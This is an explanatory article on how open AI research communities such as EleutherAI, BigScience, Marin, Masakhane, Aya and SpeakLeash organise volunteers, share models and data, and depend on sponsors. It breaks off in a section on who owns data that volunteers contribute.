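# Open-source research communities in AI: how they organise, what they discover, and where governance does not reach them

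## What is an open research community in AI?

An open research community in AI is a group that does AI research and lets outsiders join the work, usually online, across several countries and often without pay. Since 2020, such groups have built language models, the text datasets used to train them, and software that researchers use to test them. The best known is EleutherAI, which started as a chat server for enthusiasts and is now a small non-profit institute. BigScience, a research workshop, brought together more than a thousand people to train the language model BLOOM, released in 2022. LAION assembles very large image datasets. Marin, which started in 2024, trains large models and lets anyone follow the results during training.

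In AI research, "open" can mean that outsiders can have what a group makes, or that they can watch the work and take part in it. People often confuse the two. Many companies now share what they make but don't let outsiders watch the work or take part in it.

### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture to produce an output from a given input. A large model has billions of parameters, and people usually give a model's size as that number. Anyone with a copy of the weights and code to run them can use the model on their own machines, and the developer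 has no practical way to take that copy back.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Starting from scratch, the model learns grammar, context and a good deal of general knowledge from a very large body of text. The result is usually called a base model, the term used in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open model projects. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's latest model trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), with about 80 days scheduled on 768 Nvidia GB200 chips.

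Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data to change what it does. Developers fine-tune a base model before release so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests. People who download the weights can then fine-tune it again for a language, a medical specialty or any other purpose, including ones the developer would not want. Many more people fine-tune models than pretrain them because fine-tuning costs far less.

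### Open results

A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers it learned in training for anyone to download, run and modify. The licence can still impose conditions. Lambert (2026) classifies these licences in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, uses one that lets people modify and sell the model freely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a custom licence that requires businesses selling access to the model to make a separate agreement above a threshold of 20 million dollars. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms.

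Open-source AI meets a stricter standard. The developer publishes the weights and code, along with either the training data or enough information about it for others to study and rebuild the model. The reference text is the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (2024). For the data, which was always the difficult part, the agreed test is whether a skilled person could use the information to build a substantially equivalent system, according to InfoQ (2024). A developer can therefore pass without releasing the data itself, as long as they explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and processed it.

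Few prominent models meet the definition. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe it requires. Lambert's examples of open-source models come from EleutherAI, Marin, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them.

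How much the missing data matters depends on the research question. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director, James Landay, dismisses weights alone as "open distribution". He argues that without the data, outsiders can only test the finished model and guess how the training text shaped its cultural assumptions or how fairly it treats different populations. That seems right for those questions, but plenty of research needs only the weights. Lambert also lists weights-only models, from Meta's LLaMA to Alibaba's Qwen, that researchers have relied on for years.

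### Open work

Open participation means that people outside the founding organisation can take part in the research itself, not just use its results. Most developers of open models do not offer it. Linåker and colleagues call the usual pattern "develop-then-release", in which one team builds the model with little outside help and everybody else gets involved after the weights are released. They name EleutherAI, BigScience and Marin as projects that let a community take part from the early stages.

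Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, give the fullest inside account of an open research community. They took part in EleutherAI, which had no formal membership. Anybody could join its server on Discord, a chat service. The group's rule was to hold research discussions where anyone could read them unless there was a reason not to, and the only private channels were a few for administration and moderation. Visitors could therefore read about the failed experiments and half-checked hunches that a published paper would leave out.

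An appendix to the same paper compares EleutherAI with other groups. The entries on access for BigScience, LAION and EleutherAI in the table below come from that appendix. The table also includes a company and a newer project.

| Who | What they publish | Who can watch or join the work |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, with its model Muse Spark Open | Weights, under a custom licence | Company staff; outsiders get the finished model |
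| BigScience | Weights, code and data | Invited participants, in a Slack workspace closed to everyone else |
| LAION | Image datasets | Anyone can join the public Discord server, but much of the research happens in private threads and on a second, private server |
| EleutherAI | Weights, code and data | Anyone, on a public Discord server |
| Marin | Weights, code, data and running logs of experiments | Anyone, on GitHub and Discord, while training is under way |

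Meta is the clearest case of a developer that ranks high on one scale and low on the other. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, which are very valuable to anyone with the hardware to run it, but Meta gave outsiders no part in deciding how to build the model.

BigScience is harder to classify. Its Slack workspace was closed to non-participants, yet Linåker and colleagues counted over 1,000 contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations. Lambert classes its model, BLOOM, as fully open, but BigScience released it under a licence with restrictions meant to prevent harmful uses, and the open-source tradition does not allow developers to rule out particular uses.

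The appendix is four years old and EleutherAI's own people wrote it, so some allowance for pride is in order. Their claim to be the only major research lab working mainly in public view was arguable then and is out of date now. Marin describes itself as an "open lab", shares its experiments and mistakes as they happen, and invites anyone to contribute a new architecture, dataset or training method. During an earlier run, of a model with 32 billion parameters, the error measure kept jumping upwards, and outsiders who were following along offered their opinions. Marin's retrospective records that some said the run was doomed, others hedged, and others thought the jumps looked acceptable. (The team kept going, changed the design partway through, and got a decent model out of it.)

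Open membership also does not mean that everyone who joins can help. EleutherAI intends its server for working researchers and asks people who are still learning about AI research mainly to observe. How such groups divide work and make final decisions is a separate question from who may join.

### From a chat server to an institute

In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and gave access only to selected users. That July Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a Discord server, first called LibreAI and later EleutherAI, for people who wanted to replicate the model in the open. Leahy already had access to many of Google's machine-learning chips through a Google research programme. In an account of its first year, EleutherAI wrote that nobody really expected to get far, but "it was the height of a pandemic" and they had little else to do. Most of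 the early members came from outside academic machine learning. Phang and colleagues mention software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so EleutherAI made its own dataset, about 800 gigabytes of text called the Pile. It published the paper on the Pile on 1 January 2021 and announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, the next day. CoreWeave would lend the chips to train a model on GPT-3's scale. In return, EleutherAI would publicly acknowledge CoreWeave, work on a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Neither side paid the other. Nearly every large project by an open research community has had a sponsor, such as a company, state body or charity, that supplies computing power, staff or money.

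EleutherAI's first models were GPT-Neo, in sizes of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Members kept them on their hard drives for months because they thought of them as practice, and were surprised by the response when they released them in March 2021. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed a few months later. The group trained it on spare Google chips while a worldwide shortage of graphics processors held up the main project. GPT-NeoX-20B came out in early 2022, after what one member, in EleutherAI's second retrospective, called a "year-long odyssey" of shipping delays and debugging. With 20 billion parameters, it was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world.

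GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth of the size of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and EleutherAI never trained a model that large. A few months after GPT-NeoX-20B's release, BigScience matched GPT-3's size with BLOOM, which it trained on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer, with Hugging Face coordinating the project.

Meanwhile, other organisations were growing out of the server. A biology group outgrew its channel and became OpenBioML. Louis Castricato started CarperAI, which worked on training models from human preferences, and Tanishq Abraham started MedARC for medical uses of AI. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, a company for alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend). These new organisations reflected well on EleutherAI but also drew people away from it. In early 2023 EleutherAI announced that it would become a non-profit research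 institute, saying that doing cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors". More than twenty regulars could now do research full time. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the funders, including the AI company Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and the design company Canva.

EleutherAI says it now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. That is somewhat fewer paid staff than it announced in 2023. Most of the work still happens on its public Discord server, where the organisation does not distinguish sharply between employees and volunteers.

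### After companies began giving away stronger models

Also in early 2023, EleutherAI stopped trying to train the largest open model. It said it had only tried because researchers needed a model like GPT-3 to study and nobody would give them one. By then others were releasing large models, so EleutherAI could do the research it had wanted the models for. Meta released its first LLaMA in February 2023, before the big Chinese releases, so competition from China does not explain the shift.

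The Chinese releases made the shift very hard to reverse. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has ten entries for 2025 and 2026. Nine are Chinese, and the tenth is OpenAI's gpt-oss. Mozilla looked at which models people used in August 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Eight of the top ten had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. According to Stanford HAI, the strongest open-weight models that month were Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Both have more than two trillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B, and are too large for a few dozen volunteers with borrowed chips to match.

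Communities turned instead to what the companies leave out. In 2023 EleutherAI published Pythia, a family of models with snapshots from throughout training and a record of each model's training data order, so that researchers can study how models learn over the course of training. Its Evaluation Harness became a standard tool for measuring open models. In 2025 EleutherAI followed the Pile with the Common Pile, a dataset of openly licensed text. It also works on safeguards that still hold after someone fine-tunes an open-weight model, and runs a yearly mentored research programme for newcomers. Much of this is useful because strong weights are now free to download.

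Marin is the exception, since it went back to training large models. According to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026), the project began with borrowed Google chips and aimed to match an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which it did on most tests. The next model, the one with the jumps, showed that one full-time employee could not look after a large run on scraps of borrowed hardware. Marin then joined Open Athena, a non-profit, and grew from one full-time employee to ten. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) credits the foundation of Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Lori Huang with donating computing power for the newest model, which has 535 billion parameters. The team published its forecast of the result in advance and let the public follow the run live. Pretraining finished on 5 November 2026, almost four weeks ahead of the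 announced date.

Dial describes Marin as "in the approaching-the-frontier camp", not as a contender for users' first choice. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) places Snowball, an earlier and smaller Marin model, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, which gives some idea of the gap. That is close enough to be useful for research, but it took a salaried team and very large donations. Even well-funded non-profits find this work hard to sustain. Ai2 plans to continue its fully open OLMo models, but GeekWire reported in 2026 that Ai2's board was asking whether trying to keep pace at the largest scale is the best use of charitable money.

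## How do volunteers in several countries run a research project together?

Most work in open communities is far smaller than training a model with 535 billion parameters, and it usually starts with one person. Phang and colleagues write that new projects at EleutherAI tend to come from newly published work or from a question that an existing project raised. Nobody has to approve the idea. A member brings it up in a public discussion channel, and others reply with suggestions or describe similar things they have tried.

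The member then usually runs the first experiments alone and recruits volunteers if enough people take an interest. Once the group has a definite plan, it can ask for some of EleutherAI's shared computing power, such as graphics processors or access to a cluster. The project may also get its own channel for technical discussion. Passers-by read these channels like a newsletter, and some stay to help fix a problem. When the project ends, EleutherAI announces it to the whole server if EleutherAI members did a significant part of the work.

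This order suits an organisation with many curious people and few chips. An idea that nobody else cares about takes up a few of one person's evenings, and EleutherAI gives out computing power only after volunteers have put in some of their own time. But it probably favours ideas that catch people's interest quickly over useful but dull ones.

Volunteers work together almost entirely in writing. EleutherAI holds a few regular voice chats, including reading groups, but projects rarely use calls, so people on opposite sides of the world can work on the same problem without being awake at the same time. Newcomers can also catch up without a briefing by reading a project's messages from the start. The server has only a few general channels, and several conversations often overlap in the same channel. Phang and colleagues admit that this can get chaotic, but think it is worth it because members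 notice what others are working on.

EleutherAI sometimes hands a project to whoever suggested it. Its interviewee in the study by Linåker and colleagues said that the staff often like an idea someone brings them but have nobody free to run it, so they ask that person to take charge. Phang and colleagues have seen newcomers with little background in computer science lead projects within weeks, but this is anecdotal, and they don't report how many others tried and gave up.

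### Why the core team keeps control of shared software

EleutherAI is much stricter about software that other people rely on. Its two main libraries are GPT-NeoX, for training language models, and the Evaluation Harness, for testing them. The interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that dozens of users run the training library in production and thousands run the evaluation library. The core team takes suggestions about both but makes the decisions itself, to keep the design consistent and avoid updates that break what users have already built.

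Researchers use the Evaluation Harness to compare models that different groups tested months apart. If a volunteer changes how the software words a question or marks an answer, new scores are no longer comparable with old ones, and people may not notice for some time. A bad idea in a project channel, by contrast, mostly wastes the time of the people who had it. Shared software therefore needs a maintainer with the authority to accept or reject changes, and it helps if that person will still be around next year.

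Outsiders rarely change GPT-NeoX, because few people know enough about training large models. Those who do mostly use it at work, in universities or companies. One outside contribution concerned mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the model processes each token.

SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation that builds a language model called Bielik, divides its work similarly. The founders make the critical decisions about training, while the wider community has built tools for collecting data and answered more than 60,000 survey questions on whether texts were toxic. SpeakLeash's interviewee thought that involving 300 people in the training would be "very unoptimized". Hundreds of people can label text without interfering with each other, but a training run has one set of settings, and a mistake in any of them affects everything that follows.

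### BigScience's working groups and committees

BigScience needed more formal organisation than EleutherAI because its participants had to build one large model together, by a fixed date, on a borrowed supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes the project from the inside. The project grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and representatives of GENCI and IDRIS, the French bodies that built and run the Jean Zay supercomputer. The machine had almost 2,700 graphics processors, and the group soon decided to train a model with around 100 billion parameters.

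The project began with ten working groups and grew to 30 as people with other kinds of expertise joined. The groups worked on model design, engineering, data, evaluation, law and ethics. Each had one or more chairs who kept the work moving, and organisers encouraged people to join several groups so that members could share information between them. A few groups, including one on biomedical data, became separate projects.

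BigScience's document on its organisation describes the committees above the working groups. The scientific steering committee included everyone in the collaboration at the time, about 260 people, and could only give non-binding advice. A second steering committee, for people with a stake in the supercomputer, could veto decisions about how the project used the machine or what data passed through it, if two-thirds of its members agreed. Its job was to make sure that BigScience followed the rules for a public facility and did not harm the other researchers who depended on it.

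BigScience made ordinary decisions by consensus. Before moving ahead, a group had to address the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. Most discussion was in writing so that people in distant time zones could take part. The Slack workspace was closed to outsiders, but the working documents were in a shared online folder and anyone could read them by default. Akiki and colleagues found that they still needed live meetings for subtle points, but these were hard to arrange with participants on every continent.

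The organisers also wanted a shared statement of values before they trained anything, so participants wrote an ethical charter. It rests on value pluralism, which here means that people may rank values differently without treating any as unimportant. The drafters separated lasting values, such as inclusivity, from those that are means to an end, such as working across disciplines, which a later version could replace. They alternated between live meetings every two weeks and written comments. Few people joined in until they had a first draft to argue about. Participants adopted the final text through a questionnaire, which reached those with no time for ethics meetings but left less room to dispute individual points. Working groups later applied the charter's values to their own problems.

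BigScience was only partly self-governing. Linåker and colleagues report that Hugging Face had between 12 and 45 people working on the project full time, and that most of its employees took part in the working groups. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. Akiki and colleagues report that when a deadline arrived without consensus, the founding institutions, mainly Hugging Face, often assigned staff to solve the problem. They think it "far from certain" that the project would have achieved as much without that help. Three of the seven authors worked at Hugging Face, so they had some reason to credit it generously, but the interviews also suggest that its role was important.

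### How many people really took part?

More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience and got access to its communication channels, according to Akiki and colleagues. The organisers could trace a direct contribution to the released model, data or other products for 365 of them, or about 30 per cent. The 308 contributors whose locations they mapped lived in 38 countries. These counts of contributors and countries are lower than the figures usually given for the project, which are over 1,000 people from 66 countries.

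The headline figures seem to cover everyone who signed up, while the smaller ones cover people who contributed to the result. Both can be accurate, but "over 1,000 contributors" is a generous description. The figure of 38 countries is also somewhat doubtful, because the paper's list has only 29 entries, some of them territories, and omits the United States, where the largest group came from.

However, 365 is probably an undercount of the people who were useful. Someone could spend months in meetings on data governance, talk a group out of a bad plan, and never appear in the record of a dataset or a piece of code. Such unrecorded work is unlikely to account for all of the more than 800 others. Some presumably signed up out of curiosity, and some arrived late and could not find anything to do. In a survey at the end, participants complained that there were so many channels and groups that people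 who joined later struggled to get oriented.

Open communities normally have far more members than active contributors. SpeakLeash has over 3,500 passive members on its Discord server and about 100 active ones, according to Linåker and colleagues. BigScience got many people to contribute by comparison, though "active" and "traceable contribution" are different measures. To recruit people, its organisers first sent 200 to 300 targeted invitations, many of them personalised, and then an open invitation that attracted about 1,000 people.

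Only 24 people, 2 per cent of those who registered, answered BigScience's final survey. Almost 70 per cent of them said they would join a follow-up project and nobody ruled it out, but people who had lost interest months earlier were unlikely to answer. The complaints are more informative because they came from people who had stayed. Respondents liked communication within their own group much more than communication between groups, and they disliked the dominance of English. When asked what to do differently, most wanted more steering, more funding or the chance to join earlier.

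### Are committees worth the time?

EleutherAI's interviewee had seen how BigScience worked and was critical of it. "Committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus," the interviewee told Linåker and colleagues, adding that when a decision has to guide dozens of people, they need compromise rather than agreement. A maintainer with authority can choose an option that most people can live with and move on, while a group that has to answer every concern may spend weeks looking for one that everyone likes, which may not exist.

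Akiki and colleagues chose consensus because they objected to how companies were building language models. They thought that developers trained models before asking questions about them, and that the people most likely to be harmed had no say. They admit that a much smaller team could have trained a multilingual model, with a few modelling groups, the engineers, and some people to filter text from an existing collection. But they wanted more people, from more places and disciplines, to help decide what to build.

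If the aim is a trained model, the criticism is right, and BigScience's own account largely supports it. The work on data shows the problem well. In principle, a group should settle how to govern data before it looks for sources, and find the sources before it cleans and analyses the text. The supercomputer's schedule did not allow for that, so groups had to do much of this at the same time, with mixed success. Consensus made more sense for questions where it mattered whose views counted, such as the ethical charter. It seems a poor way to decide which task comes next, and that was where Hugging Face ended up supplying programme managers. (There were two of them, one full time and one part time, and Akiki and colleagues strongly recommend that future projects assign people to that role early.)

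### Five ways to organise an open model project

Linåker and colleagues studied 14 projects, including EleutherAI and BigScience, and sorted them into five organisational forms, mainly by who has authority over the model.

| Form | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Company staff, who may listen to requests from users | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM |
| One research institute | The institute, which often works with partners under contract | AI Singapore's SEA-LION, Ai2's OLMo |
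| Several research organisations | The partners, who divide the work in a joint agreement | OpenGPT-X, with ten German organisations |
| Grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor | A core group for critical work; members for their own projects | EleutherAI's Pythia, SpeakLeash's Bielik |
| Grassroots project with a company sponsor | Volunteers and the company, which sometimes has the final say | BigScience's BLOOM |

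The two grassroots forms are more alike than they appear in the table. Linåker and colleagues classify Aya, a multilingual project run by the non-profit arm of the company Cohere, under the non-profit form in their results and the company form in their discussion, and it could reasonably go in either. In both forms, a small group with paid staff keeps control of the decisions where a mistake would be serious.

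The interviews usually lasted between 30 and 60 minutes. To choose projects, the researchers began with a list of the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face. The list included no community-driven projects, so they added projects they already knew about, and 11 of the 17 interviewees came from these additions. Two researchers checked the coding of each interview, and the team sent the findings back to the interviewees to verify.

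Interviewing developers is a sensible way to get a first picture of how such projects work, but it is weak evidence of how common each form is, because the sample consists mostly of well-known projects that succeeded. The researchers did not interview volunteers who had tried to contribute and given up, and developers may describe their own projects more kindly than others would. EleutherAI and BigScience had one interviewee each. One of the researchers also works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects.

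Linåker and colleagues describe the develop-then-release pattern using an old comparison from open-source software between a cathedral, which a few experts plan, and a bazaar, where anyone can set up a stall. Most model projects are cathedrals during pretraining and become bazaars after release, when outsiders no longer have to coordinate with the model's makers. Even in grassroots projects, people who join before release mainly work on data and evaluation.

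### Public code review at Marin

Marin, which started too late to be in that study, is trying to open up the cathedral stage using the ordinary practices of open-source software. Under Marin's contribution rules, someone who wants to compare three optimisers, the methods that adjust a model's weights during training, first opens an issue, a public discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub. There they describe the change, the size of the models they will train and how they will measure the outcome. They also have to write down in advance what they expect to happen.

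Next, the contributor submits the code as a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the project. It must include a test small enough to run on one local graphics processor and a rehearsal of the full experiment, so that reviewers can see roughly what it will cost. Reviewers check the code and the result of the small test. If they approve, the full experiment runs, and the contributor posts the results and analysis on the original page. One named person is responsible for each issue. Marin asks people to keep experiments narrow and to open new issues for follow-up questions.

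EleutherAI's process relies on enthusiasm, since a project grows if enough people want to work on it. Marin's relies more on review of a written plan. That involves more paperwork, but outsiders can see why the team spent its computing power on one idea and not another. The written prediction also makes it harder to present a lucky result as an expected one. Marin does the same for its large runs. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and then did better than that. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

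Review takes up the time of people who understand the code, and open projects are short of them. Marin hopes AI can help with review. It wrote its rules for human developers but expects an AI agent to help enforce them in future. The rules already direct agents to instructions for preparing pull requests.

An open project can still be short of people, as Marin was in the summer of 2025. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the team's account of training its 32-billion-parameter model, describes how students had left for internships or holidays by June. That left one full-time research engineer, with advice from a few PhD students when their dissertations allowed. The engineer kept the run going all summer while mostly working on other Marin projects. Several attempts to stop jumps in the error measure failed before a design change worked. Near the end, the team found contaminated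 mathematics data and a fault in how the software shuffled the text, and had to repeat the final stage.

The model still beat the previous best fully open model of its size on 32 of 42 tests. On the blog, the team takes this as evidence that a few people with good tools can train a serious model. Hall's more cautious conclusion about the same run, that one employee was not enough, seems safer. The blog belongs to Google, which lent the chips, and the post praises the chips a good deal. The method is also hard to recommend because it would have stopped working if one engineer had been away for long.

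### Volunteers who drift away

The students at Marin had other things to do over the summer, and communities that run mainly on volunteers have this problem all year. Phang and colleagues describe a familiar pattern at EleutherAI in which someone joins a project with great enthusiasm, gradually does less, and delivers the promised work late or never. Few people announce that they are leaving, so the others may wait weeks before realising they have to do the work themselves.

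*How to structure open science collaborations online* gives Scotti's advice from leading MindEye, a brain-imaging project on the Discord server of MedARC, the medical group that grew out of EleutherAI. Much of the advice is about how to avoid depending on people who haven't yet proved reliable. Newcomers first watch a group video call in silence and then get a small task, such as reproducing an existing analysis. Important work goes to people with a good record, and two volunteers may do the same task in case one disappears. Scotti also wants the project leader to be someone who would be doing the research anyway, such as a PhD student writing a thesis on it.

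Scotti advises against private calls with newcomers who have not yet shown that they are serious, because leaders can spend all their time training people who then vanish. This means that a capable but shy beginner who needs half an hour of somebody's attention to get started will not get it. But Scotti is generous with credit, and would list as an author anyone who wrote code that helped the project, even if the final paper did not use that code.

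Credit matters because volunteers often receive no money for their work. BigScience had no legal entity that could raise money or hire staff, so it could not pay contributors. Akiki and colleagues write that people took part because they believed in the project or hoped to gain something later, such as a publication or a job. When contributors had deadlines from their employers, their work on BigScience had to wait. Masakhane, a community for African languages, relied on volunteers to look after its members. After those volunteers moved on, it decided to hire a community manager.

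Working in public puts some of that credit at risk, because other people can read an idea and publish it first. Phang and colleagues call this a significant concern, especially when a company or a rich university group can run the experiments faster. EleutherAI has accepted the risk for the sake of the benefits, and sometimes cites its own social media posts to show that it had an idea earlier. Scotti says that theft is not much of a problem in practice. Neither gives figures, and the risk probably depends on the subject. In 2022 many well-funded groups were working on language models, and any of them could have used EleutherAI's ideas straight away.

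In August 2025 EleutherAI held its first Summer of Open AI Research, a mentored programme for newcomers. The idea came up in the server's off-topic channel after members noticed that many newcomers wanted to help but had no obvious way to start. EleutherAI writes in a May 2026 retrospective that it had no budget and expected about 100 applications, but received more than 500 in two weeks. After what it calls a "somewhat chaotic" review, it accepted 142 people for 12 projects. Two projects stopped after the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end.

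That is a retention rate of 70 per cent, which the organisers found surprisingly good. If people were spread evenly, the two abandoned projects had about 24 members in total, so many of the 43 who dropped out may have left because their project was abandoned. Retention is probably much lower on ordinary volunteer projects, since these participants had competed for a place, had a mentor, and knew when the programme would end. Still, some of them kept working for months after it ended. The programme led to at least four conference workshop papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants involved.

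The organisers expected more people to drop out in 2026. EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research*, the programme's web page, does not give the number who started or finished, so it is too early to say whether they did. It does show that the second edition lasted five weeks and offered 16 projects, which have produced three workshop papers so far. The advertised team sizes add up to between 26 and 71 places, at most half of the previous year's intake. Teams may have grown, though. One astronomy project advertised one or two places, but its paper has 14 authors, including the five mentors. The expected commitment ranged from six to 30 hours a week. Gonçalo Paulo of EleutherAI led or co-led four of the 16 projects, so the programme also depends on a few people.

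### What happens when a sponsor leaves

A volunteer project can replace people who leave, with some trouble, but losing access to computing power can stop everyone at once. When Stability AI paused the free cloud computing it had provided for MindEye, people went back to whatever machines they had at home and, in Scotti's words, "collaboration slowed dramatically". They also lost a shared system where everybody worked on the same files with the same software. On that system, a student with an old laptop could run the same experiments as a researcher with an expensive workstation. MedARC later got shared computing from another company, Sophont.

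A sponsor can also change a project's plans without withdrawing. Marin began its 2025 run on chips that Google could take back at short notice, and when these became harder to get, the team moved to an older type, according to the Google Open Source Blog. The move required only a small software change. BigScience had less freedom because its time on Jean Zay was limited, so groups had to prepare the data in parallel and the project could not wait for every discussion to finish.

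Sponsors usually get something back. Linåker and colleagues report that operators of public supercomputers told developers that large training runs are a good test of new machines. The interviewee from BigScience said that the project had shaped Hugging Face's website and software libraries, and that participants later took code and methods to AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere. These benefits give a sponsor reasons to help with one project but not necessarily the next, and a community has little to bargain with once the sponsor has learned what it wanted to know.

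Projects can reduce the risk of losing a sponsor by having several. In 2022 Phang and colleagues thanked six sponsors of EleutherAI, which makes it less vulnerable than MindEye was. But the sponsors were not interchangeable. Someone who gives money cannot quickly replace a cluster, and code written for Google's chips may need changes before it runs on Nvidia's.

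## Who takes part, and what do national borders prevent?

Some communities need speakers of a particular language more than they need chips. Companies build models mainly from text that is plentiful and profitable, which leaves out most of the world's 7,000 or so languages. People who don't speak these languages can't easily fill the gap, because they can't tell a good translation from a bad one. Masakhane works on African languages, SpeakLeash on Polish, and Aya on as many languages as it could find speakers for.

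### Masakhane

*Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that only five of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main language technology conferences in 2018 were African. Africa has more than 2,000 living languages. Luo has over four million speakers, but in May 2020 Wikipedia had no articles in the language.

Masakhane began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, as an online effort to build translation systems. *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper by its members, lists three goals: to build a community of African researchers, to make datasets and tools, and to develop a way of doing distributed research that others can copy. The members listed their names in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all" in logic), which stands for the whole community.

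Masakhane's organisers recruited at the school, meetups and universities, then through Twitter, workshops and the press. They set no entry requirements, because few people in sub-Saharan Africa get to go to university. Members meet by video every week, vote on the agenda and publish the notes, so nobody has to attend every time. Those without computing power can follow a tutorial that trains a small translation model on Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's machines. Within a year, Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

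Members choose what to work on. Some Nigerians translated their own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, including religious stories and undergraduate theses. A Namibian member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a programmer access public records buried in internal software.

Eleven members also corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, often with help from family or friends. Researchers usually score translation with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the machine's wording matches a reference translation. The Dendi model scored 22 on text from the same missionary collection as its training data, but 0.27 on a Covid-19 survey whose translation a Dendi speaker had corrected. The Igbo model's score fell from 35 to 12, while the Yoruba model's rose from 39 to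 86. The survey's unfamiliar medical words were partly to blame, along with the usual test, but it took a Dendi speaker to discover that the output was useless.

In return, members get training, contacts and publications. Nekoto and colleagues report that 86.5 per cent of respondents to a voluntary survey had found mentors or collaborators through Masakhane, though this is weak evidence because it probably represents 32 of only 37 people. More than ten participants had published workshop papers by then. Masakhane's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that several people it had mentored went on to graduate degrees abroad, though this may not keep researchers in Africa. More money is now available for this kind of work. *LINGUA Africa Funds 26 Projects Covering 50+ African Languages* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one programme that ties its funding to uses in health, farming and justice.

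### Aya and SpeakLeash

Aya asked less of each person and attracted many more people. Cohere's non-profit arm wanted examples, each pairing a request with a good answer, to teach a model to follow instructions in many languages. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where anyone fluent in a language could write new examples, edit existing ones or rate other people's. Contributors earned two points on a public leaderboard for writing an example and three for thoroughly editing someone else's.

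Over eight months, 2,997 people in 119 countries registered. The organisers prioritised 101 languages, but many attracted too few contributions, and the finished dataset has about 204,000 examples in 65 languages. Wolof was not on the original list but was added because its speakers contributed so much. The larger Aya Collection covers 114 languages, mostly through templates and machine translation.

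Small technical choices affected who could join. At first people could only sign in with a Discord account, which shut out people in countries where Discord is unavailable or little used, so the team added Google accounts. Almost half of users used a phone browser. Cohere's interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that the team often held the same meeting in four time zones, and that some volunteers who led work on a language preferred WhatsApp.

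Of the 101 languages, 42 were European, but Asia supplied 59 per cent of contributions, Africa 27 per cent, and the rest of the world 14 per cent. Singh and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that people differ in how much free time they have, how they feel about sharing data, and whether they think existing technology serves their language badly. Cohere's interviewee favours the last explanation, saying that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen because they knew that models had left them out.

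Aya's contributors were unpaid. Most got points and the prospect of better models in their own language, and some also got authorship. Of the dataset paper's 33 authors, 14, including the first author, give the volunteer community as their affiliation.

SpeakLeash is a Polish community that develops a language model called Bielik. Polish has far more digital text than Luo or Wolof, but the big developers had little reason to give it special attention. People join through Discord to collect and label text, and they have built applications that record which of two answers people prefer. The founders train Bielik at the Cyfronet supercomputing centre. They started from a model by the French company Mistral, which saved them the cost of pretraining. SpeakLeash's interviewee said that hardly anyone else in Poland has the expertise to train models. Contributors get a free model that handles Polish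 well and a public leaderboard for checking its performance.

### Who owns what volunteers give?

An interviewee from Masakhane told Linåker and colleagues that others had collected many African datasets before the community existed, and that Africans then had to pay to use them. African universities found them too expensive, so little research got done. Critics call this data extraction, meaning that outsiders gather language, speech or knowledge from a poorer community and most of the value ends up elsewhere.

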